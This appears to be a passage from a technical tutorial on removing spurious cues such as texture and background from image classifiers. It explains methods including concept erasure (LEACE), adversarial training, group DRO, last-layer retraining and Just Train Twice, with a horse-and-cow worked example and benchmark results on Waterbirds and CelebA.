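| 100% | 4 | 50 | 92.0% |

Fisher's method can discount a nuisance only if the nuisance varies within a class. When every coat matches in training, the only texture variation within a class is measurement noise, so the coat looks fairly dependable. The 92% in the last row is still high only because the outlines are so clear. If the noise in the shape reading doubles, to a standard deviation of 0.2, the rule gets 84% of these horses right when 5% of the training examples are exceptions, but only 2% right when there are no exceptions.

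### Nuisance attribute projection

Speaker recognition has a similar problem. A system has to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, but a different telephone can change the sound as much as a different speaker can. Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell addressed this in 2004 with nuisance attribute projection, which deletes the directions in which recordings of the same person differ most. Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, describe the steps:

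1. Turn each recording into a long list of numbers, x.
2. Average the lists for each speaker, and subtract that average from each of the speaker's recordings. What remains is mostly the effect of the telephone and the line.
3. Find the few directions in which these remainders vary most. They form the columns of a matrix U, chosen to minimise the total of ‖(I − UUᵀ)(x − speaker's average)‖².
4. Replace each x by x − UUᵀ(x − x₀), where x₀ is the list for a general model of all speakers.

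Vesnicer and Mihelič estimated 40 such directions from 4,551 recordings of 305 people, each recorded in at least eight sessions. They tested the method on 31,418 comparisons and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. It fell from 7.5% to 6.1% with a support vector machine and from 9.9% to 6.4% with a likelihood-ratio test. They suggest that the support vector machine improved less because it already filters out some of the variation between telephones.

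For animals, the equivalent data would be several pictures of the same horse when it is clipped, in its winter coat, and wet and muddy. In the horse and cow example, the within-class variance is 4.04 for texture and 0.01 for shape, so the method would remove texture and keep shape. It would remove texture even if every coat matched its species, because the texture reading is noisier.

But that success depends on the units. If someone multiplied every shape reading by 100, its variance would become 100 and the method would delete shape instead. Nuisance attribute projection doesn't take into account whether a direction also separates the classes, whereas Fisher's method weighs variation within classes against separation between them. Within-class covariance normalisation is closer to Fisher's method, because it scales directions down instead of deleting them. *NAP and WCCN* (Kajarekar and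 Stolcke, 2007) compared the two techniques, which start from the same within-speaker covariance matrix, and found normalisation more sensitive to the choice of background speakers.

### Subtracting a background dataset

Sometimes there are no class labels, but it is easy to collect pictures that contain only the nuisance. Contrastive principal component analysis uses these as a background dataset. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, which for photographs often means lighting or scenery. The contrastive version, which Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, introduced, finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

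vᵀ(C_target − α·C_background)v

Each C is the covariance matrix of one dataset, and α sets how heavily to penalise variation that also appears in the background. Setting α = 0 gives the ordinary method. As α approaches infinity, the penalty leaves only directions in which the background does not vary.

Suppose the target dataset is an unlabelled mixture of horses and cows, and the background dataset consists of close-ups of both animals' hides, with no outlines visible. At α = 0, the chosen direction is almost entirely texture. At α = 2, it is shape + 0.10 × texture, which puts 73% of the horses with cows' coats on the same side as the other horses. At α = 10, it is shape + 0.012 × texture, which puts nearly all of these horses on the correct side.

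Abid and colleagues pasted handwritten zeros and ones onto photographs of grass. The digits were hard to tell apart in a plot of the first two components from ordinary PCA. They formed two clusters under contrastive PCA with α = 2 and 5,000 pictures of grass alone as the background dataset. Pictures of bikes or sky worked about as well as grass, so the background dataset need not match exactly. To choose α, Abid and colleagues try 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group those that give similar results, and show the user a plot from each group.

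The method is a tool for exploring data, and the evidence for it is mostly plots in which known groups become visible. This evidence does not establish that the new directions improve a classifier. The clusters could also reflect another difference absent from the background, such as the animals' size.

### Erasing a labelled nuisance

If someone has labelled the coat in each picture, linear concept erasure can remove it from the representation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can predict a nuisance better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the nuisance. Among all the linear adjustments that achieve this, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) makes the smallest change. It chooses the adjustment r that minimises the average of ‖r(x) − x‖², subject to zero covariance between r(x) and the nuisance z. The solution is

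r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

1. Subtract the average and multiply by W, which rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part that varies with the nuisance. For a nuisance with two values, such as horse coat and cow coat, this is a single direction.
3. Undo the rescaling with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original representation.

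In the main test, which used text, the researchers removed gender from the representations that the language model BERT computed from short biographies, and then predicted each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the representations with gender removed, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the difference rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement. Retraining after erasure can therefore restore some of a nuisance's influence, which needs to be measured again.

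Concept removal has also helped image classifiers. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) breaks CLIP's image representations into concepts, uses text descriptions to find the ones that describe the background, and rebuilds the representations without them. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife camera pictures, accuracy rose from 6.23% to 18.8%, which is still too low to be useful.

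### How erasing the coat can erase the animal

LEACE does badly on the horse and cow example. The covariance with the coat is 4 for the texture reading and 0.45 for the shape reading, because horses usually have horse coats. With only two features, just one combination has no covariance with the coat:

shape − 0.1125 × texture

| Animal | Typical value after erasure |
|---|---|
| Horse with a horse's coat | 0.05 |
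| Horse with a cow's coat | 0.95 |
| Cow with a cow's coat | −0.05 |
| Cow with a horse's coat | −0.95 |

The noise in this combination has a standard deviation of 0.15, so the best rule correctly classifies only 63% of the ordinary animals and 65% of all animals. Before erasure, the shape reading alone was over 99.9999% accurate. Even after erasure, anyone who knows the species can still read the coat, because among horses the value is near 0.05 for one coat and near 0.95 for the other.

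In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is general. If a label and a nuisance are associated, a linear method that removes the nuisance across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave the nuisance detectable within a class. Their November 2026 study tested four image encoders on 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, and found that the nuisance was still detectable within classes after LEACE in all four. The same effect may explain why the difference between men and women, which was measured within each profession, returned in the BERT experiment, since LEACE equalises only the overall averages.

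Task-conditional LEACE removes the average difference between nuisance groups within each class. In the horse and cow example, the two coats differ only in texture within each species, so the method removes texture and keeps the shape information. On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the nuisance was the presence of a chest tube, the method recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. It needs labels for both the class and the nuisance.

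An engineer should also check whether the nuisance can still be predicted within each class. After ordinary LEACE, a linear classifier fitted to the same data cannot predict the nuisance, by construction, so its failure doesn't show that the nuisance is gone. In the X-ray test, classifiers used to detect chest tubes from the erased representations did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues designed these checks for privacy, where any remaining trace matters, whereas in classification a trace does harm only if it affects the classifier's decision.

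*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes a different remedy, SPLICE (called SPLINCE in later papers), which removes the nuisance while exactly preserving the representation's covariance with the label. It did less damage than earlier methods on two text datasets. It cannot help with the two-feature example, because only one combination of the features has no covariance with the coat, and rescaling that combination does not make it less noisy.

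A second limit of linear erasure is that nonlinear classifiers may still be able to recover the nuisance. Suppose a feature is near 0 for every horse coat and equally often near +1 or −1 for cow coats. Its average is the same for both coats, so LEACE doesn't change it, but squaring the feature reveals the coat. This matters little if only a linear last layer follows the erasure, but a deep network can use the feature in later nonlinear layers. *LEACE* describes a version, tested on language models, that erases the nuisance at every layer in turn. The paper also conjectures that reliably blocking all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the representation requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

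### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal tries to hide the nuisance from nonlinear classifiers too. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict the nuisance from the representation, while the main network learns to predict the label and make the adversary fail. The main network minimises

L_label − λ·L_nuisance

where L_nuisance is the adversary's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, engineers insert a gradient reversal layer between the two networks. It passes the representation forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradients coming back from the adversary by −λ. A single training step therefore makes the adversary better at its task and the representation less useful to it.

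This kind of game also works with a linear adversary. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, a predecessor of LEACE, as a game between a linear predictor and a projection that can remove only a limited number of directions. LEACE uses a formula instead of a game and ran about a hundred times faster than RLACE in the BERT experiment.

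If the adversary can predict the coat no better than chance, the main network usually becomes less accurate. If the network's predictions must be statistically independent of the coat, it has to predict "horse" for the same share q of animals with horse coats and with cow coats. Since 95% of the first group and 5% of the second are horses, it can be right for at most q + 0.05 of the first and 1.05 − q of the second. The average of these limits is 55% for any q between 0.05 and 0.95. Even a perfect shape classifier fails this requirement, because its predictions match the coat 95% of the time. As with linear erasure, the remedy is to compare coats only within a class, or to balance the training data first so that coat and class are unrelated.

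### The texture-penalised prototype network

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, September 2026) used an adversary to reduce texture reliance without texture labels. Each training picture was left clean or altered with blur, speckle noise or a random colour change, and the adversary had to identify which. The main network, a pretrained ResNet-50, learned features that made this difficult.

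The method combines this penalty with prototypes, which are learned lists of numbers that represent typical parts of an object. Each class has five prototypes. The network scores how well every location in the picture matches every prototype. For each prototype, it then averages the scores of the best-matching half of the locations, which leaves out much of the background. The network uses these averages to choose the class.

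The researchers trained on 20,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes and tested on the 2018 conflict images. In the table's last column, each image combines the texture of a training class with the shape of a class not in the training set, such as an elephant.

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Texture answers, unfamiliar shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.1% | 55.1% | 70.3% |
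| With the penalty only | 19.1% | 48.2% | 56.7% |
| With prototypes only | 16.2% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| With both | 29.8% | 29.7% | 40.5% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 33.8% | 39.8% | 54.7% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only slightly, from 99.06% to 98.16%. Texture answers fell by 25 points but shape answers rose by 11, so more than half of the lost texture answers became ones that matched neither cue. The vision transformer still recognised more shapes.

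Anilkumar Girija and colleagues report that familiar textures have more influence when shapes are unfamiliar, because every network gave more texture answers. The simplest explanation is that the correct shape was no longer among the possible answers. Among answers that did not match the shape, the ResNet-50 chose the texture 68% of the time on familiar shapes and 70% on unfamiliar ones. For the full network, the figures were 42% and 40%. The rise in texture answers therefore does not show that texture has more influence when the shape is unfamiliar. It still matters in practice, because a classifier whose only labels are "horse" and "cow" cannot label a donkey correctly, and the donkey's coat may determine which wrong label it gives.

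It is also unclear how much the adversary contributed. Blur, noise and colour distortion raised shape bias on their own in experiments by Hermann and colleagues, and this study included no network trained on the altered pictures without the penalty. The version with only prototypes can't serve as that comparison because it is a checkpoint from early in training, when the ResNet-50's own weights were still frozen. Speckle noise is also a rough substitute for fur, so removing information about noise from the representation may still leave information about whether a coat is sleek.

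### Building a model of texture

Labelling every texture in a photograph collection is impractical, but researchers can build a model that detects little except texture, then remove what it detects from the classifier's features. *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called HEX, which uses the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table that counts how often a pixel of one grey level lies next to a pixel of another. A striped coat, for example, gives more pairs of light and dark pixels than a plain one. The table does not record where in the picture the pairs occur, so it contains almost no information about the animal's outline.

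The researchers reduced images to 16 grey levels and built a trainable version of the table. To check that it captured texture, they trained it on digits from four datasets. Its output identified the source dataset about 70% of the time (chance is 25%), but the digit only about 15% of the time (chance is 10%).

HEX then works on a batch of training pictures:

1. Compute class scores F_A from the ordinary representation and the texture table together.
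2. Compute class scores F_G from the texture table alone.
3. Remove from F_A everything that a linear regression on F_G can explain: F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)F_A.
4. Train the network on the remainder, F_L. In use, switch the texture table off.

The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Each network was trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. HEX raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 67.0% to 70.2%, with the largest gain on cartoons (63.1% to 69.7%) and almost none on photographs. An adversarial version that used the same texture table reached 69.5%. A method about three times as large that was also given the style of each training picture reached 70.3%.

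HEX did worse on photographs of office objects, lowering accuracy in two of three tests, in one of them from 40.5% to 34.3%. Wang and colleagues see this as encouraging, because the training and test pictures in those two tests had similar backgrounds, so a network that ignored backgrounds would lose a useful cue. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results. They also report that training can be unstable, and that the texture table captures some of the signal, so HEX removes that part of the signal too.

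ReBias uses a whole network as its model of texture. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, train an ordinary ResNet-18, f, alongside a BagNet, g, that sees only patches 43 pixels wide. The objective is

min over f of { L(f) + λ·max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g·L(g) ] }

L is the ordinary classification loss. HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two sets of outputs depend on each other and is zero only when they are independent. Training alternates between the two networks. The BagNet learns to classify from small patches while staying as similar as possible to the ResNet, and the ResNet learns to classify while becoming less like the BagNet.

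Making the two networks' features completely independent would be a mistake here too, because networks that both recognise horses must produce related features. Bahng and colleagues therefore use HSIC, a measure of dependence, as a penalty and weigh it against accuracy. The penalty discourages some local shape along with texture, because small patches can show ears and hooves.

The first test of ReBias used handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds. In training, each digit nearly always had its own background colour, and in the test the colours were random. The second network processed each pixel separately, so it could use colour but not shape. RUBi, in the table, is an earlier method that uses a biased network to adjust the main network's scores.

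| Training digits with their usual colour | Ordinary | HEX | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 10.4% | 10.8% | 13.7% | 22.7% |
| 99.7% | 33.4% | 16.6% | 43.0% | 64.2% |
| 99.5% | 72.1% | 19.7% | 90.4% | 76.0% |
| 99.0% | 89.1% | 24.7% | 93.6% | 88.1% |

ReBias had the best average accuracy, 62.7% against 51.2% for ordinary training, but its advantage came from the datasets with the fewest exceptions. With 1% exceptions, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. HEX did badly because its grey-level table was the wrong model for a colour shortcut. For someone planning a repair, the most important result is that raising the share of exceptions from 0.1% to 1% lifted the accuracy of ordinary training from 10.4% to 89.1%, a far larger gain than any method achieved at a fixed share.

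The second test used photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. The researchers sorted the photographs into clusters of similar texture and gave every combination of texture and class equal weight to estimate accuracy when texture doesn't help predict the class.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Texture-balanced accuracy | ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | Corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
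| ResNet-18 | 90.8% | 88.8% | 24.9% | 54.2% |
| BagNet | 67.7% | 65.9% | 18.8% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-18, stylised pictures | 88.4% | 86.6% | 24.6% | 61.1% |
| ResNet-18, ReBias | 91.9% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 57.5% |

ReBias improved every score, including ordinary accuracy, which is unusual for a method of this kind. But the texture-balanced score is a weak test of texture reliance. Balancing the textures lowered the BagNet's score by only 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for the ordinary ResNet-18, even though the BagNet was built to depend on small patches. The gain on ImageNet-A is better evidence that ReBias helps with misleading pictures, though networks misclassify those pictures for many reasons besides texture.

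### Why every method needs an assumption

A method that learned to separate coat, outline and lighting using only pictures would make all this preparation unnecessary. It would produce a disentangled representation, in which changing one property of the scene changes only one number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove that learning such a representation from pictures alone is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data.

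Suppose two independent properties, a and b, generate every picture, and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

u and v are also independent, with the same bell curves, and a and b can be recovered from them exactly. A world generated by u and v would therefore contain the same pictures, equally often. If a is the coat and b the outline, then u and v each mix the two, and it is impossible to tell from any number of unlabelled pictures which pair is the real one. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent properties with a probability density, giving infinitely many alternatives in which every new number depends on every original property.

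The proof doesn't rule out success in practice, because real pictures may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. They also didn't find that better-separated representations let a later classifier learn from fewer examples. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. The datasets contained simple or computer-generated objects, so separating a cow's hide from its outline in photographs is unlikely to be easier.

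The choice of method therefore depends on what the engineer knows or can collect.

| Available information | Method to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels, with varied coats in every class | Fisher's discriminant on the network's representation | A coat that never varied in training |
| Several pictures of each animal in different conditions | Nuisance attribute projection | Deleting a direction that also carries shape |
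| Pictures of the nuisance alone | Contrastive principal component analysis | Clusters that have nothing to do with the label |
| Labels for both class and coat | Linear erasure within each class | Nonlinear traces in later layers |
| Only the knowledge that the nuisance is a small-scale pattern | ReBias, or HEX for grey textures | Removing useful local shape |

When labels for both class and coat are available, reweighting the training examples or retraining the last layer is simpler than erasure and should be compared with it. For any of these methods, the test set should include ordinary animals as well as ones with the wrong coat. In the LEACE example, the feature after erasure correctly classifies nearly every horse with a cow's coat but fails on more than a third of normal horses.

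## Using examples that break the correlation

Most training sets contain a few pictures in which the label appears without its usual nuisance. In the horse and cow example, these are the 500 animals with the other species' coat. Ordinary training gives them only 5% of the weight. Giving them more stops the coat from being a useful cue, without the need to repaint pictures or erase anything from the representation.

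### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the standard benchmark for such methods, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from all other birds, called landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear against an ocean or lake, and about 95% of landbirds appear against a forest.

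The accuracies in the table are for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and come from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*.

| Group | Training pictures | Share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 96.3% |
| Average, weighted by share | 4,795 | 100% | 97.3% |

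The worst-group accuracy is 72.6%, almost 25 points below the average. The two mismatched groups contain 5% of the pictures but about half of the errors. If accuracy on waterbirds over land rose by 20 points, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, so an engineer who watches the average would hardly notice the improvement.

### Weighting the groups

The simplest fix is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. Each mismatched horse or cow then counts 19 times as much as a matched one, and the coat no longer predicts the species. At the first training step, the average of y × the texture reading is now zero instead of 3.6. The texture weight therefore stays at zero, while the shape weight grows as before.

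Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training. Its aim is to minimise the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (average loss of network θ on group g)

Sagawa and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight q.
2. Pick a group at random, then a picture from it, and compute the loss ℓ.
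3. Multiply that group's q by exp(η·ℓ), and rescale all the weights to sum to 1.
4. Take a gradient step on the picture, scaled by the group's q.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 2 multiplies a group's weight by 1.22 and a loss of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.01. Groups that keep a high loss soon dominate training.

This stops working when the network memorises its training pictures, because every group's loss is then close to zero and there is no worst group to favour. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test pictures.

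| Training | Ordinary loss | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every picture | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| With 10,000 times the usual weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Preventing memorisation makes ordinary training much worse, since the network stops fitting the rare birds first. Group DRO, however, needs it to work. On CelebA, where the task is to classify hair colour and gender is the nuisance, group DRO without extra regularisation scored 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. With strong weight decay it scored 86.7%.

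Models also generalise worse to small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n pictures. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Fixed weights based on group size achieve most of group DRO's improvement over ordinary training. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for fixed weights and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. The standard errors are between 1 and 4 points, so group DRO's advantage over fixed weights is probably real but modest.

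Both methods need a nuisance label for every training picture, although the labels can be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" on CelebA and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the features alone and change only how the network weighs them:

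1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the data.
2. Discard the last layer.
3. From held-out pictures with group labels, keep the whole of the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Fit a new last layer to these pictures by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different samples, and average the weights.

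Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by about 4 points on both. Reusing training pictures for the new layer worked considerably less well than using held-out pictures.

This could work only if the ordinary network had already learned to recognise the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different match rates and tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

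| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, usual pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. The shortcut was more in the last layer's weights than in the features.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so Waterbirds alone can't show that training with a shortcut produces good features. Better evidence comes from networks trained from scratch on Shah and colleagues' paired pictures, which place a digit above a car or truck. When the digit matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a new last layer could classify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit always matched, this near-match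 disappeared for vehicles but remained when the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. A few exceptions during feature learning therefore help even when the last layer is trained on balanced data.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used the same procedure to compare learned features. Features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods such as group DRO, while the architecture and pretraining made a large difference. An engineer with a limited budget would probably gain more from a better pretrained model than from a special loss for training the features.

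Reliance on texture is harder to remove this way than reliance on a background. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on stylised pictures raised its shape bias from 21.4% to only 34.0% and cut its ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on stylised pictures gave a shape bias of 81%. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured the shape bias of two networks from the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which had not reported it. The network trained on stylised and ordinary pictures together scored 34.7%. The one then trained further on ordinary pictures alone scored 20.5%, slightly below a network trained only on ordinary pictures, so a stronger preference for shape cannot explain its better accuracy.

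*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) splits the training set in two and trains the features on one part and the last layer on the other. This suits an engineer who has no separate balanced set. The method compared well with group DRO, which Nguyen notes can overfit small groups.

### Making the nuisance and the label independent

Groups work for a nuisance with a few values, such as two coats. Some nuisances, such as the scenery around an animal, are different in every picture. In their 2021 paper, Puli and colleagues propose nuisance-randomised distillation for such cases. Its first step gives each training picture the weight

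p(y) / p(y | z)

where y is the label and z the nuisance. A horse with a horse's coat gets 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, and a horse with a cow's coat gets 0.5/0.05, or 10. For scenery, the engineer trains a model to predict the label from the scenery alone and uses its output as p(y | z). That model must not have trained on the pictures it weights, since memorised labels would spoil the estimate.

After weighting, the nuisance z alone no longer predicts the label y, but features that mix the two can still cause errors. Suppose one feature is y − z plus noise and another is y + z plus noise. Both still predict y when y and z are independent. If the first is noisier, the best classifier for the weighted data gives more weight to the second. In a new setting where z is usually −2y, the second feature is about −y and indicates the wrong class. Adding the two features cancels z and leaves 2y plus noise,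 which predicts y however z is related to it.

The second step, distillation, therefore looks for a representation r(x) that maximises

(average log-probability of the right label) − λ·I([y, r(x)]; z)

where I is the mutual information between the nuisance and the label and representation taken together. A second network estimates it during training. Puli and colleagues prove that an ideal representation of this kind never does worse than guessing from the class frequencies, whatever the link between nuisance and label.

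They made their own split of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. They used a 14-pixel border around each image as the nuisance, so they didn't need background labels. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, compared with 90% for a network trained on balanced data. These figures are averages over the shifted test set, not worst-group accuracies. On chest X-rays from two sources, with the source as the misleading cue, accuracy rose from 37% to 61%, which is better than chance but far too low for clinical use. Each test set had only 400 images.

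The guarantee depends on every nuisance value occurring with every label. If only one horse in a thousand had a cow's coat, each such horse would get a weight of 500, and a few photographs would strongly influence the training. The border must also contain no signal. For coats, the engineer would need a patch of hide with no outline in it, which is harder to cut out automatically than a border.

### Without labels for the nuisance

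When nobody has labelled the coats, the mistakes of an ordinary network can reveal the exceptions. Liu and colleagues turn this into a method called Just Train Twice:

1. Train a network for a limited number of passes.
2. List the training pictures it gets wrong.
3. Copy each of these several times into the training set.
4. Train a new network on the result.

In the horse and cow example, the animals that the texture rule misclassifies are almost exactly the 500 mismatched ones. If the training set included each of those 500 animals 19 times, the coat would no longer help distinguish horses from cows.

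Real error lists also include pictures that don't break the correlation. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. The published rates imply a list of about 260 pictures, of which roughly 50 were waterbirds on land, 70 were landbirds on water and 135 were waterbirds on water, whose background was not misleading. The waterbirds on water were probably listed because waterbirds are the rarer class. They were still useful, since removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every listed picture with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy only from 86.7% to 86.0%, so the method appears to work by correcting the proportions of the groups rather than by finding especially informative pictures.

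The list of misclassified pictures ends up empty if the first network trains for too long, and full of ordinary birds if it trains too briefly. On Waterbirds, training it for 40 to 60 passes worked well. Mislabelled pictures are also a risk, because a good first network's correct answers for them count as errors, and the second stage then trains on extra copies of them.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, train two networks side by side. The first uses the loss (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by p^q. With q = 0.7, a picture with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient and one with p = 0.1 keeps 20%, so the first network concentrates on what it already finds easy. The second network gives each picture the weight

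loss of first network / (loss of first network + loss of second network)

A horse with a cow's coat might have losses of 3 and 1, for a weight of 0.75. An ordinary horse might have losses of 0.05 and 0.45, for a weight of 0.1.

The test used coloured digits whose colour matched the digit in 99.5% of training pictures. Accuracy on pictures with unrelated colours rose from 35.3% to 63.4%, slightly above the 59.7% for group DRO, which uses the colour labels. When the colour matched in 95% of training pictures, accuracy rose less, from 77.6% to 85.4%.

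The method works only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the signal. Nam and colleagues swapped the roles in a similar dataset, making colour the label and the digit the nuisance. Ordinary training reached 99.97% accuracy, so there was no shortcut to correct. Using the method on such data would give extra weight to examples that are hard for other reasons, such as being mislabelled.

### Searching for harmful features

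Error lists do not identify the misleading cue. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such cues in all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each class, they multiplied the network's features for the training pictures by that class's last-layer weights and applied principal component analysis to the results. The class score is then a constant plus a sum of contributions α, one per component. They generated a picture that maximised each α, starting from plain grey. A researcher examined ten components per class, looking at these pictures alongside the training pictures that activated each component most.

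This took about 13 hours, or 45 seconds per class. After a second person had checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. One was the bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues then collected real photographs that contained a spurious feature without the object. Four ImageNet models labelled pictures of feeders, including some with bees on them, as "hummingbird".

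The repair, SpuFix, needs no retraining. It subtracts a component's contribution from the class score whenever that contribution is positive:

new score = old score − sum over spurious components of max(α, 0)

They report less dependence on the features with negligible loss of test accuracy, including in models with quite different architectures.

However, the search would miss the cow's coat because it is on the animal. The researcher marked a component as spurious only if it mostly showed an object that did not belong to the class and the network's attention was mainly outside the class object. Someone looking for texture shortcuts would have to change the instructions and then decide for each class whether the coat is part of the signal.

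### When there are no exceptions

If every horse in the training set has a horse's coat, weighting has nothing to work with. The data fit a coat rule and an outline rule equally well. DivDis, from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, learns both and postpones the choice:

1. Give one network two output heads, and train both to label the training pictures correctly.
2. Show the heads unlabelled pictures from the place of use, and penalise the mutual information between their answers.
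3. Find the unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, and have a person label a few.
4. Keep the head that gets more of these right.

Penalising mutual information pushes the heads towards different cues. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could use the same cue as the other and give the opposite answer on every new picture.

On a version of Waterbirds whose training set had no birds on mismatched backgrounds, DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, while an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8% or 36.0%. DivDis with four labels also beat last-layer retraining with 128 labels, although it had also used the unlabelled validation images. On the original CelebA task, it reached only 55.0%.

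The unlabelled pictures must include some in which shape and texture don't match. If every horse in the pictures also has a horse's coat, two accurate heads have to agree on every horse. There may also be more than two cues, and Lee and colleagues can choose only from the heads they trained.

### Comparing the results

The table gives worst-group accuracy. For the last two columns, the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy, as someone without group labels would have to.

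| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | Waterbirds, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation | 72.6% | 47.2% | not given | not given |
| Weighting by group size | Training, validation | 88.0% | 83.3% | not given | not given |
| Group DRO | Training, validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | not given | not given |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | not given | not given |
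| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure | Validation | 78.0% | 77.2% | 44.1% | 24.4% |
| DivDis | Validation | 85.6% | 55.0% | 81.0% | 55.0% |

Most methods described as not using group labels still need them for choosing settings. Without them, Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure do worse than ordinary training. A small number of labels may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with 119 labelled pictures, and 76.0% with half as many. With several hundred labelled pictures, it is probably better to retrain the last layer on them than to use them only for tuning.

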